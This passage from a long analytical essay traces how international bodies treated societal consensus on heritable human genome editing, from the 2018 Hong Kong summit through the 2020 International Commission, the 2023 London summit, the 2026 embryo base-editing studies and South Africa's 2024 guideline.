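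Only the last of these criteria, attention to societal effects, concerns society, and it requires much less than consensus. Researchers can study effects such as stigma or unequal access without asking whether anyone agrees to the editing. A team could pay close attention to the effects on disabled people, find that most disabled people object, and still satisfy the criterion.

In the next sentence, the committee wrote that public acceptability "will likely vary among jurisdictions, leading to differing policy responses". In 2015, the committee had cited the bans in many countries as one reason the criteria were unmet, and had asked nations to harmonize their rules. In 2018, it still wanted common regulatory standards, but it expected countries to disagree about heritable editing and did not treat the disagreement as a reason to wait.

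The committee's criticism of He followed the same pattern. It listed four flaws: an inadequate medical reason, a poorly designed protocol, a failure to protect the people in the study, and a lack of transparency. Baltimore had told the audience right after He's talk that the consensus condition was unmet, but the statement he then signed as chair did not mention it.

The committee gave no reason for the omission and may only have wanted to keep the history brief in a hectic week. But its footnote on existing guidance cited as examples the 2017 National Academies report and the 2018 Nuffield report, both of which had replaced consensus with public input or debate. Baylis later wrote that the organizers had "expressly eschewed" the call for consensus, though "expressly" is too strong because they never argued against it.

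### What the pathway contains

The committee described the pathway in two sentences. It would require:

1. Following accepted standards for clinical research, including the criteria in recent guidance on genome editing.
2. Setting standards for preclinical evidence (results from cells, animals and embryos in a dish) and for the accuracy of the edits.
3. Assessing the competence of the people who run the trials.
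4. Setting enforceable standards of professional behavior.
5. Building strong partnerships with patients and patient advocacy groups.

Patients are the only people outside medicine and research on this list, and they are more likely than most to want the technique. The committee addressed the wider public in a separate proposal for an ongoing international forum that would "foster broad public dialogue", help underserved groups gain access, share information about regulation, and keep a registry of planned and ongoing experiments. It did not make progress on the pathway depend on the forum's discussions, so researchers could finish all five items while public discussion was still under way.

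### Daley's explanation

Daley, by then dean of Harvard Medical School, argued for the pathway onstage the day after He's talk. Daley feared the scandal had nearly ended discussion of ethical uses, and he urged the audience not to "stick our heads in the sand".

He said that in 2015 "prohibition was really called for" because nobody understood the science well enough. He mentioned the consensus condition, but he called the conditions "targeted goals" and this one "an approach towards societal consensus". The 2015 committee had required consensus before anyone went ahead, whereas a researcher can approach a goal for years without reaching it.

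Daley then argued that expert opinion had moved. The National Academies committee had written in 2017 that trials "might" be permitted, and in 2018 the Nuffield working party could envisage circumstances in which they "should" be. Daley saw this as a progression from ethical permissibility to "almost an imperative", and concluded that it was time to outline an actual pathway.

The progression is weaker than Daley made it sound. The formal 2017 recommendation already used the word "should", in the phrase "should be permitted only", and the Nuffield working party had called heritable editing permissible without making it a duty. Daley also showed a slide from Carolyn Brokowski's review of about 60 ethics statements, *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (2018). He acknowledged that the vast majority called clinical use premature, and only a small number raised the prospect of allowing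 it once the science was ready.

Brokowski's review gives a better description of the change, which it credits to the German Ethics Council. The council saw opinion move from ruling out heritable editing while the risks were unknown to calling it "permissible if risks are accurately determined". Both positions require the same evidence before anyone proceeds, and neither mentions society's agreement, but the second makes going ahead the expected outcome.

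Daley thought the off-target problem was becoming manageable, but mosaicism remained a concern and researchers still disagreed about the best way to edit embryos or check the results. He expected the first uses to be for devastating diseases such as Huntington's, Tay-Sachs, cystic fibrosis and sickle-cell disease. He put editing to lower disease risk in a middle category, which included edits to CCR5, the gene He Jiankui had just tried to disable. Daley thought enhancement was still not plausible.

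Audience members pressed Daley on consensus, and one said the reaction to He's news proved that society was far from any agreement. Daley agreed that there was none yet "either on the permissibility of any indication or any specific indication". In his talk he had limited the question to which diseases would qualify, but he now conceded that Baylis's prior question, whether to edit the germline at all, was also open.

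Another questioner asked what consensus would look like, and whether society's agreement was supposed to follow from the scientists' agreement or to shape the questions they asked. Daley replied that consensus is "virtually impossible" but "still a guidepost" and an important aspiration. He wanted scientists to seek scientific and social consensus at the same time and thought broad acceptance might be enough, as it had been for IVF. He also worried about repeating the history of genetically modified crops, which he thought had suffered from early missteps and the lack of a societal consensus.

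This is the clearest explanation that any signer of both statements gave at the summit. If consensus is nearly impossible and also required, heritable editing can never begin. Daley wanted it to begin someday, so he kept consensus as an aim but stopped treating it as a requirement. His reasoning is consistent, but the 2015 statement he signed did require consensus. His IVF example also reverses the order the 2015 committee wanted, which was agreement before any pregnancy. Most Americans came to accept IVF only around the time of the first birth.

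### From Hong Kong to the International Commission

Two weeks after the summit, the presidents of the two American academies and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published an editorial in *Science* titled "Wake-up call from Hong Kong". Cohen (2018) reported in *Draw clearer red lines around human gene editing* that they wanted international standards so that researchers could not "seek out convenient locales" for dangerous experiments. They also proposed a way for scientists to report work that broke the rules. WJCT's *Scientists Say Gene-Edited Babies Claim Is ‘Wake-Up Call’ For World* quotes their wish to maintain public trust that genome editing will "someday" treat or prevent disease.

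In March 2019, Lander, Baylis and 16 co-authors called for a temporary global moratorium in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (2019). They noted that some commentators had read the 2017 and 2018 documents as weakening the consensus requirement. The academies replied that they shared the group's concerns, but their letter did not mention the moratorium, according to *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019). Victor Dzau, president of the US National Academy of Medicine, spoke instead of an "urgent need for the framework".

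The two American academies and the Royal Society were already planning a body to write that framework, the International Commission on the Clinical Use of Human Germline Genome Editing. It had 18 members from 10 countries, most of them scientists or physicians. Kay Davies, an Oxford geneticist, and Richard Lifton, president of Rockefeller University, co-chaired it. The members included Lander and the Shanghai biologist Jinsong Li, who had both signed the moratorium call. Joining was consistent with the call, which left countries free to proceed after the pause.

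According to the Commission's report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), the academies asked the Commission to develop a framework of technical, medical, regulatory and ethical requirements for heritable editing, "should society conclude such applications are acceptable". It was to consider social and ethical issues only where they were "inextricably linked to research and clinical practice".

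The Commission's task was to work out what should happen if society agreed, but the task did not specify how to tell whether it had. In the report's introduction, the members referred to a single country instead, writing "should a country conclude". The Center for Genetics and Society's *Genome-Edited Babies* compares the two versions, and its press statement, *Setting Aside Social Concerns and Public Participation, Scientific Committee Maps a Pathway*, calls the change a rejection of global governance. That goes too far, because the Commission recommended two new international bodies. Still, the 2015 committee had left open whose agreement counts, and under the new wording one country's would be enough.

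The introduction also contains an odd summary of the Hong Kong statement. In the Commission's version, trials could become acceptable if researchers addressed the risks and "criteria on societal acceptability were met". The Hong Kong committee had asked for attention to societal effects and predicted that acceptability would vary, but it had set no such criteria.

### The uses the Commission considered

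The Commission declined to judge whether any country should ever permit heritable editing, even with a safe method. It wrote that a pathway could exist without anyone having good reason to use it. Its first recommendation reused the 2015 phrase "unless and until" but attached only a technical condition. Under that recommendation, nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers can make precise changes reliably and without unwanted ones, which they could not do in 2020.

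The members then sorted possible uses into six categories and asked whether they could describe a responsible pathway for each.

| Category | Use | Could the Commission define a pathway? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Serious single-gene disease that all of a couple's children would inherit | Yes |
| B | Serious single-gene disease that some of their children would inherit | Only in a very small set of cases |
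| C | Less serious single-gene conditions | No |
| D | Diseases influenced by many genes | No |
| E | Other uses, including enhancement and eliminating a disease from the population | No |
| F | Single-gene conditions that cause infertility | No |

"Serious" meant causing severe illness or premature death. For a first use, the edit also had to change a variant known to cause the disease into a harmless sequence common in the local population. The couple had to have no chance, or a very poor chance, of having an unaffected genetic child. The Commission defined a very poor chance as 25 percent or fewer of their embryos being unaffected and at least one failed cycle of embryo testing.

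These numbers exclude most of the couples in Daley's first group. If each partner carries one copy of the sickle-cell variant, the couple doesn't qualify, because three in four of their embryos are free of the disease. A couple with one partner who has a single Huntington's variant doesn't qualify either, because half of their embryos are unaffected. If each partner has a single Huntington's variant, one embryo in four is unaffected, and the couple would qualify after a failed cycle. If both partners have sickle-cell disease, every embryo will have it, and the couple belongs in Category A. The rule also excludes couples with good odds who object to embryo testing on principle, although Lovell-Badge had thought them eligible under the 2017 report.

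In Category B, a clinic would also edit unaffected embryos, because it cannot yet tell in time which ones are affected. The Commission ruled out transferring any needlessly edited embryo. Until researchers can identify affected embryos before editing, or reliably discard those they edited needlessly, only couples in Category A can qualify.

The Commission's standards for evidence were much more specific than earlier ones. Apart from the intended change, an edited embryo should have no more new mutations than a comparable unedited one, and it should show no sign of mosaicism. A clinic would let the embryo develop for several days and then biopsy it, and every sampled cell would have to carry the correct edit. An International Scientific Advisory Panel, which the academies or others would have to create, would assess whether the laboratory evidence was good enough. The Commission acknowledged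 that only use in people could fully prove safety.

### What the Commission asked of countries

The Commission's summary contains 11 recommendations, and only the second is mainly about society. Under it, a country should undertake "extensive societal dialogue" before deciding whether to permit clinical use. The Commission wanted the dialogue to cover moral and religious views, long-term effects on society, cost and access, and to hear from patients and their families. It also wanted people with genetic diseases and disabilities to take part in making policy, and did not want scientists and clinicians to lead all the discussions. Lawmakers would then weigh public opinion alongside the evidence. Work in a country that did not permit clinical use would stop at laboratory research, while a country that did would continue the discussion after the first births.

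In the explanation just before this recommendation, the Commission set a stronger condition. It wrote that there must be "widespread societal engagement and approval" before any clinical use. Approval is close to what the 2015 committee wanted, but the recommendation itself does not mention it, so a government could satisfy the recommendation by holding the discussion, even if the public rejected editing.

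The Commission set out its requirements for regulators in much more detail than those for dialogue. A country would need a body that reviews each application, publishes approved ones without naming the families, enforces rules of conduct and punishes violations. A country that could not meet all the conditions should not allow any clinical use. The Commission also specified a standard for the safety evidence and a panel to check it, but it did not say how much dialogue was enough or who would judge. It wrote that the mechanisms for addressing these questions lay beyond its charge.

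The British approval of mitochondrial replacement, which the Commission studied as a model, suggests that someone can make such a judgment. In 2013, after a public dialogue and an ethics inquiry, Britain's fertility regulator told the government that there was "general support" for allowing the technique "so long as it is safe enough". Parliament then approved regulations in 2015, and the regulator issued the first license in 2017, after four expert reviews of the science. But the regulator was summarizing opinion in one country on a narrower question, and general support falls well short of consensus as Baylis understood it.

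Robert Cook-Deegan of Arizona State University suggested that each nation have "a systematic process for assessing when societal consensus is sufficient" to approve the first trials. His comment appears in Angrist, Barrangou and colleagues (2020), *Reactions to the National Academies/Royal Society Report on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, in which three dozen experts responded to the Commission. He thought neither the FDA nor the National Institutes of Health had enough credibility with the wider public to do this, and that bioethics commissions had a mixed record. He also thought leaving the task to politics would mean "disorganized cacophony", so he preferred an organized attempt, though with "real trepidation" about whether it would succeed.

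The Commission left the broader social questions to a World Health Organization (WHO) committee that had first met in March 2019. The committee published its governance framework and a companion report in 2021. Ranisch, Trettenbach and Arnason (2022), in *Initial heritable genome editing*, describe recommendations to individual jurisdictions on licensing somatic and heritable editing, involving local stakeholders, and developing a global registry of research. The WHO had already opened the registry for somatic trials, which carried out one part of the 2018 forum proposal. The recommendations they describe again concern how a country should govern editing, and none is a test of whether its people have agreed.

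### "How" before "whether"

Critics had objected to the pathway before the Commission began its work. In January 2019, Benjamin Hurlbut urged readers of *Nature* to "ask whether, not how". In an essay for The Hastings Center, Baylis and Marcy Darnovsky called how to proceed ethically a "downstream and derivative question". They argued that it should wait until people had decided whether altering future generations was acceptable at all.

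When the Commission's report came out, the sociologist John Evans compared it to building "an extremely expensive bridge to a remote island" with society's money and then telling society that it need not use it. He also doubted that enough eligible couples existed for a trial in the Commission's most urgent category, and inferred that the Commission's real aim was to enable more controversial uses. Evans offered no evidence about the members' motives, and the small number of couples could just as well reflect caution.

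Arthur Caplan and Carolyn Riley Chapman had better evidence that the pathway might lead to further uses. The 2017 committee had wanted reliable ways to prevent extension beyond serious disease. The 2020 Commission instead proposed an international body that would evaluate "any proposed new class of use" and recommend whether to allow it. Formal review is probably safer than letting clinics drift into new uses, but it assumes that people will propose them. In the same collection, the geneticist Robert Williamson nearly did so. He thought the Commission should have considered APOE4, an Alzheimer's risk variant, since he estimated that 100 million people have two copies of it.

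The best reply to the critics comes from Bryan Cwik, a philosopher at Portland State University, who argues in *Gene Editing* (2021) that people cannot sensibly ask whether to edit without a model of what responsible editing would look like. The 2015 wording partly supports him, because it required consensus on "the proposed application", and before 2020 nobody had described an application precisely enough for people to judge it. A citizens' jury could judge the Commission's 25 percent rule more easily than a phrase like "serious disease". But many opponents object to altering the germline or to destroying embryos, and no detail in a protocol would change their answer. They have reason to want the question of whether to edit at all settled before researchers and funders commit years of work to the pathway. Cwik also thought the Commission had taken an ethical position, perhaps without noticing,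 when it limited the first uses to serious single-gene diseases.

Critics also complained that a scandal had become a reason to hurry. In *Challenging Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), Dickenson, Darnovsky and Katie Hasson pointed out that the organizers had called for a pathway only days after He's announcement. The timing looks bad, but the organizers justified the call by the progress of the previous three years, and Daley based his argument on reports published before the births. The complaint fits the Commission better. The academies said in *One Year After Hong Kong Summit, Developments in Human Genome Editing* that the announcement had been a "wake-up call" to agree on the requirements for permissible editing. Still, the scandal did not loosen the rules, since the Commission allowed editing for fewer couples than the 2017 committee had.

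Doudna defended detailed standards as a deterrent, writing that "bad actors" would now find it "virtually impossible" to claim, as He Jiankui had, that they were working within published criteria. She is right about that claim, because He edited embryos that had no genetic disease, and under the Commission's rules a colleague could have seen at once that they did not qualify. Renzong Qiu, a bioethicist in Beijing who had signed the moratorium call, also thought the report would help prevent another case like He's, though he still wanted "public consensus" before clinical use. The law professor Kerry Macintosh added that bans do not work, because carriers will get around them to have healthy children.

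Hurlbut thought this was He's own reasoning, and wrote that the academies had asked the Commission to define "how to do responsibly what He Jiankui did irresponsibly", on the same assumption that heritable editing was inevitable and that someone else would write the rules if they did not. Inevitability is a weak argument for a pathway in any case, because a rule against all clinical use would also make it clear to colleagues that a secret pregnancy was wrong. The Commission wanted no heritable editing in countries without the expertise or regulators to oversee it, but Gaetan Burgio, a geneticist at the Australian National University, thought it was most likely to happen there.

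## The 2023 London statement that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time"

The academies held their third summit at the Francis Crick Institute in London on 6–8 March 2023, two and a half years after the International Commission's report. The Royal Society and the two American academies organized it with Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences and The World Academy of Sciences, which works with researchers in developing countries.

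Robin Lovell-Badge chaired an organizing committee of 17. David Baltimore, George Daley and Françoise Baylis had signed the 2015 statement with him, though Baylis was not on the committee for the 2018 Hong Kong summit. Other members came from Tanzania, Ghana, South Africa and Brazil, and one worked for an association of patient organizations.

### Reasons and conditions

In the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023), the committee wrote that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". The 2015 and 2018 committees had both used the word "irresponsible", which is a judgment on whoever goes ahead. "Unacceptable" could be broader, since the public may refuse to accept something that researchers do responsibly. But the committee did not explain the change and may not have intended a difference in meaning.

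The statement said that researchers had not established safety and efficacy in preclinical work, and that governance frameworks and ethical principles were not in place. It said public discussions were continuing and were important for "resolving whether this technology should be used", and later that "societal discussion and policy debate" had not "been concluded".

The word "whether" marked a change from 2018, when the organizers had said it was time to define a pathway to trials. The London committee did not mention one. *Dispatch from the Gene Editing Summit*, published in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Biopolitical Times*, welcomed the difference as a "significant" adjustment.

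The committee then listed conditions that heritable editing would have to meet "at a minimum" before anyone used it, but these conditions do not match its reasons for calling heritable editing unacceptable.

| Why it was unacceptable in 2023 | Matching minimum condition |
| --- | --- |
| Safety and efficacy not established | Reasonable standards for safety and efficacy |
| Governance frameworks not in place | Development and testing under rigorous oversight, subject to responsible governance |
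| Ethical principles not in place | None |
| Societal discussion and policy debate not concluded | Legal sanction, at most |

Broad societal consensus is not on the list. The committee wrote "at a minimum," so it did not claim the list was complete, and a defender could say that society's agreement is one of the unstated conditions. But a company or regulator checking the list for requirements would not find it. Biopolitical Times called the phrase "notably missing" and accused the organizers of "furiously backpedaling" from it since 2015. Baylis, who had defended the consensus condition more than anyone, was on the committee that left it out. She may have influenced the return of "whether," but that is a guess.

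The London committee's safety condition, like the 2017 committee's, was looser than the 2015 one, and the committee did not define "reasonable standards."

Legal sanction was new as an explicit condition, and it is the easiest to check. No country had passed a law permitting heritable editing, so nobody could claim to have met it. South Africa's 2024 guideline, since withdrawn, briefly made this less clear. I would read "sanctioned" as requiring a law or regulator that authorizes the use, because if the absence of a ban were enough, every country that had never legislated would already qualify. Biopolitical Times considered the condition fragile because Lovell-Badge was leading efforts to lift the British prohibition. But the condition is not defective just because a parliament can satisfy it.

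### What would conclude the debate

A policy debate can end fairly definitively. In 2015, Parliament voted to allow mitochondrial replacement, which settled the question for British clinics in practice, although someone could reopen it later.

Societal discussion has no point at which it is complete. People still object to IVF almost fifty years after the first birth, and clinics offer it without waiting for the debate to end. The Nuffield working party and the International Commission both wanted discussion to continue after any approval. Taken literally, then, the committee's phrase describes something that will never happen. It could mean more loosely that a legislature has heard the arguments and voted, but the requirement for legal sanction already covers that.

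A debate can also conclude without consensus, since a vote of 51 to 49 would be enough to end it. It can conclude with a refusal, which the committee's "whether" allows for, but "at this time" suggests that the answer is only postponed.

The committee did not name a body to conclude the debate. One speaker, Simon Niemeyer, was working on the global citizens' assembly, which is about as close as anyone has come to creating such a body. According to the National Academies, he said its goal was "not so much consensus as mutual understanding". That may well be the better goal, but an assembly could achieve it without deciding anything.

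Ephrat Levy-Lahad, of the Shaare Zedek Medical Center in Jerusalem, suggested that countries that place a high value on having biological children could have compelling reasons to change their laws if editing became safe. If so, the debate would end in some countries long before others, and children with edited genomes would grow up, move to countries still debating the issue and have children there.

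### Two days and one day

The first two days were mostly about somatic editing. Victoria Gray, who had had severe sickle-cell disease since childhood, said an infusion of her own edited cells in 2019 had ended her pain. Other speakers repeatedly asked who could get such treatments. Jennifer Doudna put the price at more than $2 million per patient, while about 1,000 babies are born with sickle-cell disease every day, most of them in Africa.

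On the third day, scientists reported on editing eggs, sperm and embryos, and a panel discussed whether there was a good reason for heritable editing. Tina Rulli, a philosopher at the University of California, Davis, argued that heritable editing cures nobody, because it is used when a couple is deciding how to have a child, before there is a sick baby to treat. She said the couple could instead test embryos, use donated eggs or sperm, or adopt. She concluded that clinical trials would be unethical because the benefit could not justify the risks.

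César Palacios-González of Oxford replied that a clinic might decide to edit after the embryo already existed, when editing could be the only way for that child to be healthy. His reply is strongest when the parents intend to transfer the embryo whatever happens, and weaker when they created it in order to edit it, because then the decision Rulli described came first.

Biopolitical Times complained that this was the only panel on whether to proceed. By its account, Lovell-Badge openly noted the effort to play down germline editing, moderators deflected questions about it, and no speaker represented disability rights. *Human genome modification*, from Inf'OGM, a French publication critical of genetic modification, objects more broadly that the summit dealt with "how to" and very little with "why". It quotes the campaign coalition Stop Designer Babies, which found the meeting "very disappointing"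 because it lacked discussion of values. The coalition also objected to the venue, the Francis Crick Institute, pointing out that Crick had once proposed paying people to be sterilized.

The organizers saw the program differently. Lovell-Badge said its main themes were science, equity, access and engagement, and Linda Partridge of the Royal Society said they had sought speakers who lived with genetic disease or came from regions absent from earlier summits. Spending two days on somatic treatments is easy to defend, because they already existed and most patients could not get them. The Hong Kong summit had also shown that one experiment could dominate a meeting.

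Still, the committee cited the unfinished debate as a reason for holding back, and its own summit did little to advance that debate. Inf'OGM is less fair to the statement, which plainly leaves open whether heritable editing should be used, but its complaint that the conditions concern supervision rather than ethical principles is accurate.

### Base editing in human embryos

Two of the scientists who briefed the summit on embryo editing, Kathy Niakan of Cambridge and Dieter Egli of Columbia University, later led studies that tested the safety condition. Another speaker, Dagan Wells of Oxford, warned that chromosomes in early embryos break unusually easily. This makes the double-strand cut of ordinary CRISPR-Cas9 especially risky in embryos.

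A base editor avoids that cut by combining a version of Cas9 that nicks only one strand with an enzyme that changes one DNA letter into another. Base editors had been used in human embryos before the 2026 experiments. *Highly efficient and precise base editing in discarded human tripronuclear embryos* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reported edits in embryos with an extra set of chromosomes, and *Human 8-cell embryos enable efficient induction of disease-preventive mutations without off-target effect* (2022) reported edits in embryos that had already divided three times.

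The Cambridge team used a base editor to disable a gene called NANOG and find out what the gene does. *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* (Bower, Orsi and colleagues, 2026) describes injecting the editor into donated eggs along with the sperm. Twelve of 28 embryos, about the normal rate for IVF, began to form a blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that can implant in a womb. Embryos that had lost the gene did not form the cells that would become the fetus.

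The researchers took 46 small samples from the 12 blastocysts and found the edit in 39. In 17 of these, both copies of the gene had changed. The other 22 had one changed copy or a mixture of cells. They found no missing pieces of chromosome in the 23 samples they checked, and very little editing at ten likely off-target sites.

Egli's team compared the two tools at the same places in the genome. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted on 1 June, targeted PCSK9, a cholesterol gene, and two genes for fetal hemoglobin. The team chose these genes because tested guides were available, not as recommended targets for editing in embryos. Three co-authors worked at Genomic Prediction, a New Jersey company that tests embryos.

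In 17 of 48 tests on embryos cut with Cas9, the researchers could not recover the target stretch of DNA, possibly because it had been lost. With the base editor, they recovered it at normal length every time, including in all 124 samples edited at PCSK9.

Finding no large deletions in 124 samples does not rule them out. If each sample had a chance *p* of a large deletion, the probability of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)^124, which stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 2.4 percent, or one sample in 42. The true uncertainty is larger because the samples came from only 40 embryos.

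The final paper, published in *Nature* on 9 September, confirmed this. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, large deletions did occur with base editing, though much less often than with Cas9. The paper's title also no longer included the words "without chromosomal alterations". AZoLifeSciences' *Human Embryos Repair Single-Strand DNA Damage Reliably but Fail at Double-Strand Breaks* (2026) gives it as "Highly efficient base editing at PCSK9 and normal human embryo development".

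The preprint had already described other risks:

- Mosaicism affected seven of the nine embryos in which the team could compare enough individual cells. The researchers think editing would have to happen earlier, before the embryo first copies its DNA.
- Off-target edits depended on the guide. The PCSK9 guide caused almost none. The hemoglobin guide edited 11 of 14 suspected sites, and the worst of these had changed in about 37 percent of the DNA the team read.
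- All 19 embryos that received the editor as RNA stopped developing within the first few days. When the team injected it as a finished protein, 8 of 25 reached the later stages. The Cambridge team used both forms and did not see development suffer overall, so the cause is unclear.

The Columbia account describes experiments in which every cell of the embryo had the edit, and the researchers grew three stem cell lines from edited embryos with normal chromosomes. But because of mosaicism, a clinic could not confidently tell successfully edited embryos from the others.

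These results fall well short of the International Commission's standard on mosaicism and new mutations. Jerabek and colleagues also noted that neither of their edits would meet the academies' rule about common variants. Egli thought that nobody can yet edit embryos safely to give carriers healthy children, Columbia University Irving Medical Center reported, and he expected the findings to discourage inappropriate use. Stepan Jerabek, the first author, told his other institute, IOCB Prague, that the goal had been basic research and not a way to modify embryos (*A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair*, 2026).

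Not everyone expects discouragement. In Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, reacted to the preprint with "The cat's out of the bag". Some scientists feared that Americans were becoming more accepting of editing embryos for enhancement. I think both reactions are reasonable. The safety condition is unmet, but the failures now look like specific engineering problems (timing, choice of guide, form of delivery), which researchers tend to solve.

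Bower and colleagues at Cambridge asked for more than the London committee had, writing that clinical use "must not proceed unless there is broad societal debate and support". Requiring support restores much of the 2015 condition. "As a scientist, you can provide the data for discussion," Egli told Zimmer (2026) of *The New York Times*, "but then essentially there you stop and let others take over."

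### Companies and the ten-year moratorium

The London committee wanted rigorous oversight of research on the technique as well as its use in patients. The two 2026 studies met this standard to different degrees. The Cambridge team worked under research licenses from Britain's fertility regulator, which reviews projects independently and inspects laboratories. Columbia's own ethics committee oversaw Egli's team. The United States has no national licensing system for such work, and private laboratories may have even less supervision than universities.

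By 2025 private companies were openly pursuing heritable editing, including Preventive in San Francisco and the New York startup Origin Genomics. Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent inherited disease. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, trained in Doudna's laboratory, and its backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Neither company has announced a pregnancy.

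A founder who promises to publish and to wait for safety data is behaving better than He Jiankui did. But nobody outside the company can enforce that promise until the company approaches a regulator, and it can choose which country's regulator to approach. Speakers in London had anticipated these problems. Joy Zhang of the University of Kent observed that China's improved ethics rules did not directly address privately funded research, and Leigh Turner of the University of California, Irvine, feared that clinics would market edits in countries with weak regulators, as they already do with stem cells.

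The industry closest to the technology also objected. On 26 March 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade body, held a panel in Washington. Ethicists, scientists, patient advocates and religious experts first discussed whether anyone should do heritable editing and then discussed guardrails (Nichols 2025, *To Do or Not To Do*), the order Baylis had always wanted.

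The three organizations then called for a ten-year global moratorium. Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* traces the call to a 21 May article in ISCT's journal *Cytotherapy*. In the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), the organizations called heritable editing too risky and "ethically fraught" for clinical use. ISCT (2025) cited missing safety evidence, few real uses while other therapies advance quickly, and "the absence of global ethical consensus".

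Scientific societies and a trade body thus brought consensus back as a reason to wait, two years after the academies' committee had left it out. These groups have an interest in the outcome, as Edward Lanphier did in 2015, since a scandal over edited babies could damage somatic treatments. The 2026 studies nevertheless support their view of the safety evidence. Their point about alternatives is more debatable. Somatic treatment can reduce the need for heritable editing, but KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that a growing number of treated patients can still pass the mutation on to their children.

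A fixed term has an end that everyone can recognize, which the 2015 conditions lacked. But mosaicism may still be unsolved and the public still divided in 2035, or researchers may solve the technical problems in 2029. Gizmodo's *When will genetically modifying our children go mainstream* raised this difficulty when it asked whether "we" will ever be ready and how anyone would know.

The call also has no legal force. The organizations meant it as guidance for legislatures, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*. They renewed it in November 2025 after news reports about the companies. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), they rejected the claim that "the technology is ready" and asked for "enforceable global governance".

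Only governments could create enforceable international rules, by passing matching laws or by joining a treaty with more members than the Oviedo Convention. At the London summit, Piers Millett reported on a survey of national rules, which found that most were not written with human genome editing in mind and that many countries had no way to detect illegal work. A global ban would need inspectors, or at least informants, to find violations before anyone could be penalized. By the committee's own criteria, responsible governance is further off than safety, because laboratories are making progress on the technical problems while no government has taken up the call for enforceable rules.

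### Whether there will be another academies' summit

The London committee called for "on-going dialogue" and continued collaboration, but it announced no date or host for a fourth meeting. The academies' intentions remain unclear. The Global Observatory for Genome Editing held a summit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in May 2025, in the same week as the *Cytotherapy* article. According to Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* (2025), the summit ended with a call for a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity, to be drawn up through a global process.

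## South Africa's 2024 guideline, its withdrawal and the national consultation

In May 2024, fourteen months after the London summit, South Africa's research ethics regulator published conditions for research that might lead to the birth of gene-edited children. It withdrew them in March 2025, saying the country needed wider consultation first. The academies' committees never had to make quite this kind of decision, because their recommendations were not binding.

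### The Council and its seven conditions

The National Health Research Ethics Council (the Council) has worked under South Africa's National Department of Health since 2006. It writes the national rules on research ethics, registers and audits the committees that review individual studies, and can recommend disciplinary action against researchers. The department's *South African Ethics in Health Research Guidelines* (2024) describes these rules as legally binding, because regulations from 2014 require health research on people to comply with them. But the Council cannot change an Act of Parliament.

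Section 4.3.2 of the 2024 edition covered heritable editing. Daily Maverick's *Ethics changes notwithstanding, creating genetically modified babies is still illegal in SA* (2024) lists the section's seven headings: scientific and medical justification, transparency and informed consent, ethical oversight, continuing ethical evaluation, safety and efficacy, long-term monitoring, and legal compliance.

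Under the first heading, researchers could aim to prevent serious genetic disorders or to provide "immunity against serious diseases", as quoted in *In defence of South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council guidelines* (Thaldar, Soni and colleagues, 2025). Donrich Thaldar, a law professor at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, leads the group of lawyers who defended the section. Immunity goes beyond the uses for which the International Commission could describe a pathway, and it was the purpose He Jiankui gave for his experiment. South Africa has a clear local reason to include it, since about 8.5 million South Africans have HIV and tuberculosis (TB) is the leading natural cause of death.

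The section had no counterpart to the consensus condition. Its nearest requirements were that the benefits to individuals and society should outweigh the risks, and that researchers should keep "stakeholders" informed. The Council did not define stakeholders, as Thaldar, Soni and colleagues (2025) concede in *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*. Each ethics committee would have had to decide whether the word meant a professional society, patient groups or the whole public, and a research team could have complied by informing a few organizations that had no say in the outcome. The Council did not define sufficient safety either.

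The Council had also consulted narrowly. A 2023 draft contained nothing on heritable editing. The section first appeared in a second draft early in 2024, with a short period for comment. According to Thaldar and colleagues, the Council consulted only the registered ethics committees, leaving out geneticists, the research groups working on the subject and the general public. Thaldar and Ciara Staunton had previously complained that an earlier draft of the guidelines had gone only to select "stakeholders" (MedicalBrief's *New draft ethics guidelines create confusion*).

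### What the National Health Act forbids

The last of the seven headings required researchers to obey the law, and South African lawyers disagree about what the law is. Section 57(1) of the National Health Act of 2003 lists two kinds of conduct. The first is to "manipulate any genetic material", including that of eggs, sperm and embryos, and the second is to engage in any activity, such as splitting an embryo. The phrase "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being" comes after both. If it limits only the second, altering an embryo's DNA for any reason is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

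Thaldar's group points out that the official text puts the closing words on a separate line, level with the opening of the sentence, so they limit both items. The group argues that otherwise DNA sequencing and IVF would be crimes too, although the government regulates IVF as a lawful treatment. This reading of the sentence is convincing, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the Act defines reproductive cloning as "the manipulation of genetic material to achieve the reproduction of a human being". Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo fits that definition if "reproduction" means having a child, but not if it means copying a person.

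The meaning of "manipulate" matters just as much. Thaldar's group uses a dictionary sense, "to manage or utilize skillfully", which is broad enough to include IVF. On that reading, the prohibition looks absurd unless it is limited to cloning. If the word means altering DNA, editing could be a crime while IVF and sequencing remained legal.

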